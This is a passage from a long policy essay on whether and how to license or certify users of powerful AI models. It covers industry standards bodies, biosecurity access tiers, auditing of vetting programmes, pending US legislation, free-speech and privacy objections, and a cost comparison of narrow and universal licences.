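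That reform isn't enough, because outsiders can later form ties to the industry, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". A computer science professor might join the board with no ties to any AI company, then accept a research grant from one and advise another's start-up fund. She would still count as a public member, but the board would have closer ties to the industry even though its rules hadn't changed. This is a particular risk in AI because the companies pay for so much of the research.

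The remedy is to test independence every year instead of once, publish members' financial interests and impose a cooling-off period when they leave. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to have stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job does not become a step towards working for an AI company. Such rules would make recruiting harder, because researchers who accepted them would give up some very well-paid work.

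Experts can also be independent of the companies and still neglect what matters to the public. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. If the body licensed users, it would also need members who could speak for applicants such as freelance researchers and small hospitals, because a board of Turing Award winners could judge whether a model is dangerous but might not notice that its application form excluded everyone without a corporate employer.

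### Enforcement without a law

FINRA can end a broker's career because the law bars unregistered brokers from working. The Authority, as planned, could not force a company to follow its rules. It could announce that a member had broken them or expel that member, but an expelled company could go on selling its models. If its members agreed to honour its decisions, the Authority would have more power over the users it licensed than over the companies that founded it, because a rejected researcher would lose access to most of the best models.

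The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary commitments as permanent could lead to a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. Londono (2026) is more hopeful about self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the September commitment as in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI open.

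Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary tests and making them compulsory later. This is sensible, since nobody should have to pass a test that doesn't work yet. But his plan relied on the government to make the tests compulsory, and the companies are now proceeding without the government. Meanwhile, they would be gathering evidence about whether their own tests were good enough to be required by law.

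Legal power isn't enough either. FINRA and its predecessor regulated Allen Stanford's brokerage while he ran a fraud of about $7 billion, selling certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. FINRA's own 2009 review found that staff had received several warnings between 2003 and 2005 but failed to pursue them properly, partly because they doubted they had authority over the certificates. An AI certifying body could fail to act for the same reason if someone it had licensed for security work used a model to attack a hospital from an account outside the scheme. To prevent this, its rules would have to cover licence holders' use of any AI model, including downloaded ones.

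### Collusion and smaller rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As The Straits Times reported, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with the three founders, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

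Hassabis's framework would give small companies some protection by putting open-source representatives on the board and exempting any model below the frontier. Any organisation could earn frontier status by building a good enough model, and he told Axios that the status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". The exemption would help a start-up until it became a serious competitor. It would then have to pass tests that, in the early years, the body had developed in consultation with the established companies. It would help to reserve board seats for smaller developers, as FINRA does for small firms, and to publish a standard that newcomers could prepare for before joining.

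Antitrust law is another constraint. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) noted that the body might need legislation to avoid competition problems. Companies can usually agree on a technical standard, but agreeing to delay their products together or to refuse the same customers is much riskier, even for safety reasons. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's essay would come close to an agreement to delay products, and a shared blacklist of users would come close to an agreement to refuse customers.

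The Supreme Court ruled on something like a blacklist in 1963. The New York Stock Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to Harold Silver, a Texas dealer who did not belong to the exchange, and refused to tell him why. The Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law because it gave him no chance to answer the charges. In later cases, courts gave exchanges more protection from antitrust claims where the SEC supervised the conduct. A Standards Authority with no public supervisor would have a weaker claim to that protection. If it told its members to cut off a security researcher without explanation, the researcher could cite Silver's case.

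### Can Congress give a private body this power?

A law could fix many of these problems by making membership compulsory and protecting the Authority from antitrust claims. But the law would raise the question of whether Congress may give that power to a private body. Frazier considers the practical case for delegation serious but incomplete. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he thinks supporters of self-regulation may not fully acknowledge its recurring failures or the constitutional barriers to it.

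Courts are mainly concerned with whether a public agency makes the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. FINRA's rules likewise need the SEC's approval.

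FINRA's punishments have proved harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA's fast-track expulsion of a firm called Alpine Securities would probably be unconstitutional if it took effect before the SEC could review it, because the firm might already have gone out of business by then.

If courts applied this reasoning to AI licences, a private body might have to let a user keep a licence until a government agency had reviewed its decision to revoke it, even if the user was suspected of designing a virus. The AI company could still suspend the account immediately under its own terms, but the Authority would have to wait for the review before banning the user from every company's models.

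Giving an agency the last word would also bring back the problem Gadinis wants to avoid, because the president could dismiss the officials who made the decisions. The Authority as now planned avoids both difficulties because Congress has delegated nothing to it. But a user it shut out could not appeal to an agency, and would have to rely on the Authority's own procedures or bring an antitrust case.

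## Independent certifiers

The Standards Authority would still belong to the companies whose models it tests. Some people who distrust that arrangement don't want officials to decide alone either, and would involve institutions that neither sell models nor answer to the president. These institutions could vouch for users or audit the companies that admit them. A detailed plan exists for vouching in biology, where scientists are used to proving who they are to get certain data and materials.

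### Managed access to biological AI

Some AI tools predict how a virus will behave or design new proteins, which could help someone make a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes four levels of risk for such tools. What a user must show to get access depends on the tool's level and on whether the user wants to download the tool or run it on someone else's server.

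| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
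| 4: high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | Such users with a specific project that needs it | Such users with a reason to need it |

Above the first level, using a tool on a server requires one step less proof than downloading it, because the host can watch for odd patterns of use and refuse requests. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and share copies that nobody can recall.

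A virologist in Uganda who wants to use the gene-therapy tool on a server would need a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. To download it, she would also have to confirm her identity in a call or with a government ID, and show that she belongs to the scientific community, for example through her publications. She would also take a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists. For a level 4 download, the checker would also look at her grant documents or contact a colleague who knows her plans.

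The list doesn't include a criminal record check. It is also less strict than companies that make DNA to order, which often ask for a signature from the institution's biosafety officer when an order resembles a dangerous pathogen.

Carter and Butchello worry that such checks favour famous universities. A scientist at a new institute may have few publications and no official email address, so they would let her give a reasonable explanation instead. One expert they interviewed wanted a person rather than software to judge the evidence, and another participant wanted access to be free or cheap. Running tools on a server also helps researchers in poorer countries, because they don't need expensive computers.

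This flexibility makes the system fairer but easier to fool, since an impostor can also invent a reasonable explanation. Regional scientific societies could help by vouching for researchers they know. Their endorsement would put little burden on the virologist and would be harder to fake than an explanation.

The framework lets a tool's developer check users, but a small university team may not have the staff to do it. The paper therefore recommends platforms that host many tools and check everyone the same way. A research funder could run one for scientists it already knows, or a new organisation could run one for everybody. Either would be an independent certifier as long as it did not profit from the tools. Some of the experts doubted that foreign scientists would trust a platform run by the US government. One said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research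 interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

### Checking the laboratory and the scientist

American law is much stricter about the pathogens themselves. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. The laboratory must also write safety and security plans, name an official responsible for them and allow inspections.

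Each scientist who will handle the pathogens then needs separate approval, which depends on an FBI check. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and several other groups. The laboratory's registration and the scientist's approval each last at most three years. Both the laboratory and the scientist can appeal against a refusal.

The FBI's check may find a conviction that an employer never heard about, while the employer may notice that a scientist has started behaving strangely. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with authorised access sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. After that, in 2012, the government began requiring laboratories with the most dangerous agents to keep assessing their staff's reliability.

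A double check like this would suit downloads of level 4 tools, which mostly interest people who work in laboratories. It would suit cybersecurity less well, because a freelancer who maintains hospital software has no institution to register. Inspections would also be less useful for AI. An inspector can find that a sample is missing by comparing the contents of a freezer with the laboratory's records, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing.

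### Private regulators with public licences

AI companies already vet users, so auditing their work might be quicker than replacing it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a system for organising such auditors, meant to combine private technical skill with public accountability. The government would decide what results it wants, license several private regulators that can achieve them and require every AI company in the field to hire one. Clark has an interest in the proposal because he co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

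They work through an example in which the aim is to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons:

1. The government sets a date by which developers of the strongest models must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts decides which testing companies get a licence. At first it applies a general principle, such as whether a company's tests give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins.
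3. The licensed companies compete for the developers' business and try to make the models give dangerous help.
4. The experts keep reviewing the testers' methods and results, and make the principle more specific as they learn.

A government could apply the same method to vetting users. It might set one target for how rarely impostors get through and another for how quickly honest applicants get an answer. It would need both, because a company could meet the first by refusing everyone.

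Dean Ball, who later criticised the June executive order, had suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). AI companies could choose a licensed private body, meet its safety standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue the company for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not have to compensate the victims of fraudulent callers.

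If a vetted user attacked a hospital, the hospital could sue the attacker, who might be abroad or bankrupt, but usually could not sue the company that had approved the attacker. This limit on liability benefits the public only if the private body's standards prevent more attacks than the fear of lawsuits would.

### The bills in Congress and the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a compulsory system. They released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. In July they turned one part of it into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. In September the legislative database LegiScan, in its entry *US HB9925*, listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

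The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside check on AI developers. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion and has more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

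The Commerce Department would license these verifiers after finding that they were independent of the AI industry. They could see a company's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems. At least every six months, a verifier would send the same report to the company and the government. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict the model.

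The bill would require licences for the verifiers but only registration for large developers. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) criticises both the bill and the earlier draft because neither would require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's law requires them to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Both laws could lose much of their force if Congress passes the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists both among the laws targeted by the bill's limits on state regulation. It also says that states could still regulate the use of AI, so they might remain free to license users.

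### How an auditor could inspect the vetting

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a company's safety practices as a whole, including its protections against deliberate misuse. An auditor with that remit could inspect a programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak in several ways:

- **Decide some cases again.** The auditor takes a random sample of approved and rejected applications, judges them without seeing OpenAI's decisions and compares the results.
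- **Send false applications.** One could come from an invented security firm with a plausible website. Another could come from a real researcher with an excellent record but no famous employer.
- **Follow approved users.** The auditor checks whether their activity matches the work they described, and how quickly OpenAI reacted when it did not.
- **Compare customers.** If big customers get approval on weaker evidence than small ones, commercial pressure may be influencing the reviewers.

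The auditor would have to choose the sample, since a company that chose it could leave out its mistakes. The auditor would also need a record, made at the time, of why reviewers decided as they did, because a reviewer who has to explain an approval after an attack may sincerely remember better reasons than the real ones. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

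Audits go out of date quickly. An audit of OpenAI's programme from spring 2026 would have described tiers that no longer existed by the autumn. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a finding should lapse when its assumptions stop being true.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a reason to look for users who were wrongly approved, but not for those who were wrongly refused. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that relies on vetting to keep criminals away from a powerful hacking model is trying to prevent such an incident, so a verifier should examine its approvals. But wrongly refusing a freelancer would rarely cause a catastrophe. A company that wanted a good report might therefore reject more honest people, unless the law also required verifiers to review refusals.

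### Why competing certifiers may become lax

AI companies would choose and pay their verifiers, much as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies, and Sexton warns that the verifiers could become rubber stamps. Fathom, which supports the bill, replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

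Hadfield and Clark similarly argue that if every regulator must achieve the results the government sets to keep its licence, regulators can compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency. They accept that this works only if the government notices when results fall short. They also say that a market with two or three AI developers could hardly support several regulators. The same problem could arise under the FRONTIER Act, whose top category would probably contain only a handful of companies.

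Under Ball's proposal, a certifier's leniency would be risky for its clients too. If the government revoked a private certifier's licence, every company it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence because of the disruption.

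*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. A regulator first decides whether to invest in detecting unsafe conduct. AI companies see how careful it is, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In the main example, a careful regulator detects 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one detects none, but being careful costs one more unit of money. The government has 1.2 units to spend per regulated company and can pay in one of two ways. A "bounty incentive" pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays it for every company it regulates, except unsafe ones it misses.

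The difference matters most when companies behave safely only if their regulator is careful:

| Payment | Careful regulator's profit | Careless regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the careful regulator scares the companies into behaving well, so it has nobody to catch and loses the money it invested. Raising the bounty to 100 units would make no difference. With the vigilant payment, the careful regulator earns its fee because nothing went wrong, while the careless regulator loses its fee. The payment works in this case if it exceeds the extra cost of being careful.

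The researchers then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing best. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies remained unsafe. With vigilant payments, many but not all regulators became careful. Very generous payments also led regulators to slow down companies whose risks were worth taking. A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate prevented more unsafe conduct than the private ones, but it also held back a lot more worthwhile development.

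These results are theoretical and were not tested on real regulators. The model also assumes that the government can find out what a private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the government to monitor AI companies closely itself, so it would still need experts even if it hired private regulators. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at only $15 million.

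One rule in the FRONTIER Act works rather like a vigilant payment. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Officials could cheaply create a similar incentive for those who audit the vetting of users, by sending companies false applications. An auditor that had judged a company's vetting adequate would lose part of its fee if the company then approved an obvious impostor.

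### When a profession guards its own door

A certifier can be independent of AI companies and still gain from denying people access. If established security firms decided which researchers could use the best hacking models, each researcher they approved might become a competitor.

Dentists in North Carolina were in a similar position. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, people without a dental licence began whitening teeth in salons and shopping centres for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, many of them warning that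 practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The whiteners went out of business in the state.

The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law, and the board replied that it was exempt as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that when people who work in an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not work in the occupation, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance. The Court also upheld the Commission's order to stop sending the letters.

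The ruling concerned state boards, so it would not directly govern a federal certifier for AI, and a purely private certifier could not claim a state's exemption. Any certifier could still adopt the Court's remedy. Security researchers and biologists should help judge applicants because they understand the work, but someone outside their profession should review the refusals and be able to reverse them.

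Amateur radio operators also examine newcomers, but they are not allowed to use their stations to make money, so they lose no business when a newcomer passes. Security researchers compete for paid work, so an outside reviewer would be an important protection for a freelancer whose examiners include her competitors.

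## The case against licensing access

Some people think nobody should need a certifier's permission to use AI, even if the certifier is competent and honest. They argue that licences concentrate power, restrain speech and shut out harmless people, and that better defences and criminal law would do more good. Several of these arguments began as replies to proposals to license developers, so they may not all apply to licensing users.

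The burden of licensing also depends on how many users need a licence. A universal licence, like the one in *The AI Driver's Licence*, would cover everyone who uses an advanced model, while a narrow licence would cover only a few dangerous abilities, such as building working cyberattacks. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, or roughly 160 million adults, used AI to find information. If each of them had to spend five hours on the proposed course and exam, the total would be 800 million hours. A narrow licence might affect some thousands of people.

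### Power for those with access

Howard (2023) made an early version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developers of the most capable models and discussed licensing them.

Howard started from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A developer that had to prevent all misuse would therefore keep the model private and offer the public a restricted service. But people with the full model can do far more than people with the service, including building the next model faster. If AI became extremely powerful, he concluded, the few groups with full access could become stronger than any state. People who wanted that power would steal the models or get senior jobs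 at the companies or government departments that controlled access.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related case against developer licences in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that if thousands of apps relied on the same model, one security flaw could affect them all, and that a model many employers used to sort job applications might reject the same person everywhere.

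Howard's point about unequal access applies to user licences. A security firm that could use only OpenAI's standard models, which refuse most advanced security requests, would struggle to compete with one that had the specialised models. The worry about everyone relying on the same model doesn't apply, because a user licence doesn't limit how many companies may build models. Howard also wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, so he may not oppose every rule for users.

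The power a licence gives its holder depends largely on whether other people can get one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" and describes how broadcasting licences came to protect their holders' businesses more than the public. Frequencies are scarce, so each broadcaster's licence keeps someone else off the air. The commission's amateur radio licences give their holders little power, because anyone can take the exam. An invitation-only list of AI users is closer to a broadcasting licence, while an AI licence with a published standard would be closer to an amateur radio licence, although its holders could profit from it.

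The objection also assumes that everybody would have the model if nobody needed a licence. Anthropic might otherwise have kept Mythos Preview to itself, in which case admitting outside organisations spread its power a little. Full public access wouldn't make people equal either, since only those with a lot of computing power can run thousands of copies at once.

A narrow licence addresses most of this argument if the criteria are open and the restriction ends once defenders have caught up. It should also cover the developer's own staff, who otherwise can use the strongest models with no outside check. A universal licence is harder to defend because whoever could revoke it could stop a person from using advanced AI for any purpose.

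### Permission to read and write

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. Opponents of AI licences argue that using a model is often a way of speaking, reading or doing research, that an official who can grant permission can also refuse it for bad reasons, and that some people will give up rather than ask for permission.

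Two articles from October 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any scheme to license a model's weights, or trained parameters, should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so puts protected expression at risk. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the digital rights group EFF argues that the government's sanctions were retaliation for the company's public refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. A court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions.

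The question about weights doesn't apply to users, because they don't publish any. In the best-known precedent, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, share an encryption program. A district court held that his source code was speech, as the legal publication Lawfare recounts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that the ruling helps the publisher of a model, because nobody can read trillions of parameters the way people read source code, and the parameters serve as instructions to a machine.

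Users have a different claim, which may be stronger. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a model. Barthold adds a right to receive information, based on several Supreme Court cases:

- In 1945 the Court struck down a Texas law that required union organisers to get a licence before recruiting workers, partly because the workers had a right to hear them.
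- In 1965 it struck down a rule under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it.
- In 2017 it struck down a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks.

The last case would be a problem for a universal licence with a background check, because it suggests that even a serious criminal record doesn't justify cutting someone off from a major source of information.

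Other lawyers think AI deserves less protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats models as tools for expression, and Salib compares rules on AI output to rules on loudspeakers. On this view, courts would usually ask whether a rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary. But another Lawfare article argues that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech", which would make regulation much harder to justify.

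A licence for a tool that breaks into computers has a good chance of surviving the more lenient test, since the danger comes from what the tool does. A universal licence would probably fail, because it would also cover a student's essay and a voter's question about an election. Biology is less clear. In Wybitul's scheme, a user would need a biosafety certificate to ask about the surface proteins of viruses, a topic covered in textbooks. A government rule like that comes close to requiring a licence to read, so the speech objection applies even to some narrow schemes.

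Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval rules, including rules on access to hosted models, if officials follow suitable procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go promptly to court and prove their case. An AI agency could follow the same procedure. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the export controls in June, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a licensing regime might be necessary but called the decision "entirely arbitrary".

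The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from turning down a customer on its own initiative. But officials can't avoid it by acting through a company. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that they may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech the officials dislike.

### People without papers, employers or money

The exclusion argument is that strong models help people earn a living and protect themselves, that certifiers rely on documents and jobs many honest people lack, and that certifiers can infer little about a person's intentions from that lack. A licence would therefore turn away many harmless people along with any attackers it stopped.

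Many people lack the documents or references that a certifier might ask for. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. A freelance programmer may have a passport but no employer to vouch for them. Certifiers could accept other evidence, but each alternative has a drawback.

| Applicant | Usual requirement | Alternative | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
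| A researcher without a passport | Government ID | A professional society or a known colleague vouches for her | An impostor may find a dishonest referee |
| A freelancer | An employer | A record of flaws she has found and reported, or a practical test | Reviewers need more time |
| A volunteer with little money | A paid account and a security key | Free certification and a free key | AI companies or taxpayers must pay |
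| Someone refused because of a software fault | Success in an automatic check | Written reasons and an appeal to a person | Detailed reasons could help impostors |

If expiry dates require frequent renewal, this is also hardest on people without an employer to do the paperwork. A short form could be enough for someone whose work hasn't changed.

A narrow licence excludes far fewer people than a universal one, but it can harm those it excludes more, because they need the restricted ability for their work. Free certification doesn't solve this, since money is only one of the obstacles. The objection therefore still applies to a narrow scheme, and the best answer is to pay for human reviewers who can consider unusual applicants.

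### Proving a qualification without giving a name

People who pass the checks can also lose their anonymity. A journalist investigating a government might avoid an AI tool that recorded her name. In *AI & the First Amendment*, a presentation to a Kentucky legislative committee, Coleman (2026) argues that requiring ID to use AI affects people's rights to receive information and speak anonymously. But courts don't reject every such rule. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

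Identity records can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked an outside supplier might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted for age checks. A leak from an AI company could be worse if it connected people's names to everything they had asked the AI.

Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this risk by letting someone prove that she qualifies without saying who she is. One method, the blind signature, dates from the early 1980s and is the work of the cryptographer David Chaum. The programmer could use it like this:

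1. She proves her identity and skills to a certifier, such as a professional society.
2. Her computer creates a random serial number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the certifier.
3. The certifier signs the disguised number without learning the original.
4. Her computer removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. She gives the number and signature to OpenAI, which can tell that the certifier approved someone, but not whom.

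In one version, the certifier publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back, if everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. Let m be the serial number, after a standard scrambling step that prevents forgery, and let r be the random number used as a disguise. The programmer sends

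m × r^e

The certifier raises this to the power d and returns m^d × r. She divides by r to get the signature, m^d. OpenAI raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is m. The certifier has never seen m, so it can't match her name to her account even if it compares these numbers with OpenAI.

OpenAI could link each serial number to one account and close that account after misuse. But investigators couldn't use the credential to find out who had carried out an attack, and the certifier couldn't tell whose credential to cancel. More elaborate systems let a court reveal the name, with some loss of privacy. For dangerous abilities that loss is probably justified, because tracing misuse is one of the main benefits of a licence. In a simpler arrangement, the certifier would keep the names, the AI company would keep the records of use, and matching them would require a court order.

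With any of these methods, what a person types can still reveal who they are. If the programmer uploads her own project's code, OpenAI can probably work out who she is. The methods also don't help someone who has no documents to show the certifier.

### Defences and punishment instead

The last argument is that society should make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, and punish the people responsible. It relies on three premises: capable models will spread whatever the rules are, a model's answer alone is rarely enough to cause serious harm, and guarding the other steps in an attack burdens fewer honest people than guarding the model.

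In their early essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that developer licences would gain a few years at most, because training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Their later work focuses less on licences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a "broad portfolio of defenses" and argue that resilience, which they consider the most neglected part of it, must become central. Such a portfolio can include a few restrictions, so their position is compatible with narrow user licences.

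The case for resilience is easiest to see in biology. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs DNA, equipment and materials as well as instructions. A company that sells DNA can check an order whether the customer's instructions came from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. Howard similarly wrote in 2023 that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers.

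The argument about falling costs also applies to user licences, because a licence for one company's model matters less once people can download something similar. Lawfare noted that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June export controls. The US government may not be able to do much about such releases, because Supreme Court rulings have left it limited room to regulate them, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026).

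But a short delay can be useful. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that defenders need a better model before attackers get one, so that they can fix their software before attackers catch up. For example, Anthropic could tell OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw before the public had a model that might find it. A temporary restriction can therefore help build resilience, as long as the certifier admits enough defenders. If it leaves out the people who maintain hospital software, the delay helps them much less.

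Punishment can deter an employee who would lose a career, but a criminal gang may be in a country that won't arrest its members. Punishment also comes too late for the victims of an engineered virus.

For most uses of AI, these limits matter little. If someone uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the police can investigate and the bank can often stop the payment, so making everybody else get a licence would be disproportionate. This is an argument against a universal licence, but not against a narrow one for abilities that could cause severe damage before anyone could respond. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is a good candidate, because attacks often have no physical step to guard and a hospital can take weeks to install a fix. A restriction on such an ability should have a published end date, and anyone who wants to extend it should have to show that defenders still need the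 time.

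## Does certifying users prevent misuse?

A licence for hacking abilities, even a narrow and temporary one, is worth the trouble only if it stops some attacks. That depends on four conditions:

1. The check can tell dangerous applicants from honest ones.
2. People who fail it can't get the same ability elsewhere.
3. People who pass it go on behaving well.
4. Nobody else gets hold of their accounts.

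Licensing can fail in several ways at once, so it may stop far fewer attackers than it refuses. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for attacks and the check refuses 80 of them. If 40 of the 80 download a model that is nearly as good and another ten buy stolen logins, the licence has stopped only 30 people. The 20 who passed the check still have access, and some users who were honest when they applied may later decide to misuse the model.

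### A million applicants

An example with invented figures shows why the number of applicants matters so much. Suppose a million people apply for a universal licence and 100 of them intend harm. The check stops 80% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. A narrow licence, for hacking abilities only, might attract the same 100 dangerous people but only 9,900 honest ones.

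| | Universal licence | Narrow licence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous people refused | 80 | 80 |
| Dangerous people admitted | 20 | 20 |
| Honest people refused | 19,998 | 198 |
| Honest people refused for each dangerous one | About 250 | About 2.5 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. The universal licence does worse because honest applicants outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among the honest ones produces many errors.

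Suppose each check costs $20 and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $1,000 in lost work. The universal licence then costs about $40 million, or $500,000 for each dangerous person it refuses. The narrow licence costs about $5,000 for each. It would probably need a more thorough check, and the people it wrongly refused would lose more because they need the ability for their jobs. But even at $500 a check and $10,000 a wrongful refusal, it would cost only about $87,000 for each dangerous person refused.

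Some attacks do far more damage than that. A 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, cost its owner about $3 billion. Refusing someone who had a one in a thousand chance of causing that much damage would be worth about $3 million. That one refusal would justify either licence, but the universal licence stops the same 80 people as the thorough narrow one at several times the cost. If the 80 were small-time fraudsters who would each have stolen $50,000, neither licence would be worth having.

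The 80% is the least certain figure. The 20 dangerous applicants who get through are also unlikely to be typical, because a criminal gang can pay for good false papers and an intelligence service can apply through a real company with real staff. A check that stops 80% of dangerous applicants may therefore prevent much less than 80% of the harm. Wrongful refusals can also reduce safety, since some of the 198 honest people refused would have used the model to find and fix flaws.

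### Permits to buy a handgun

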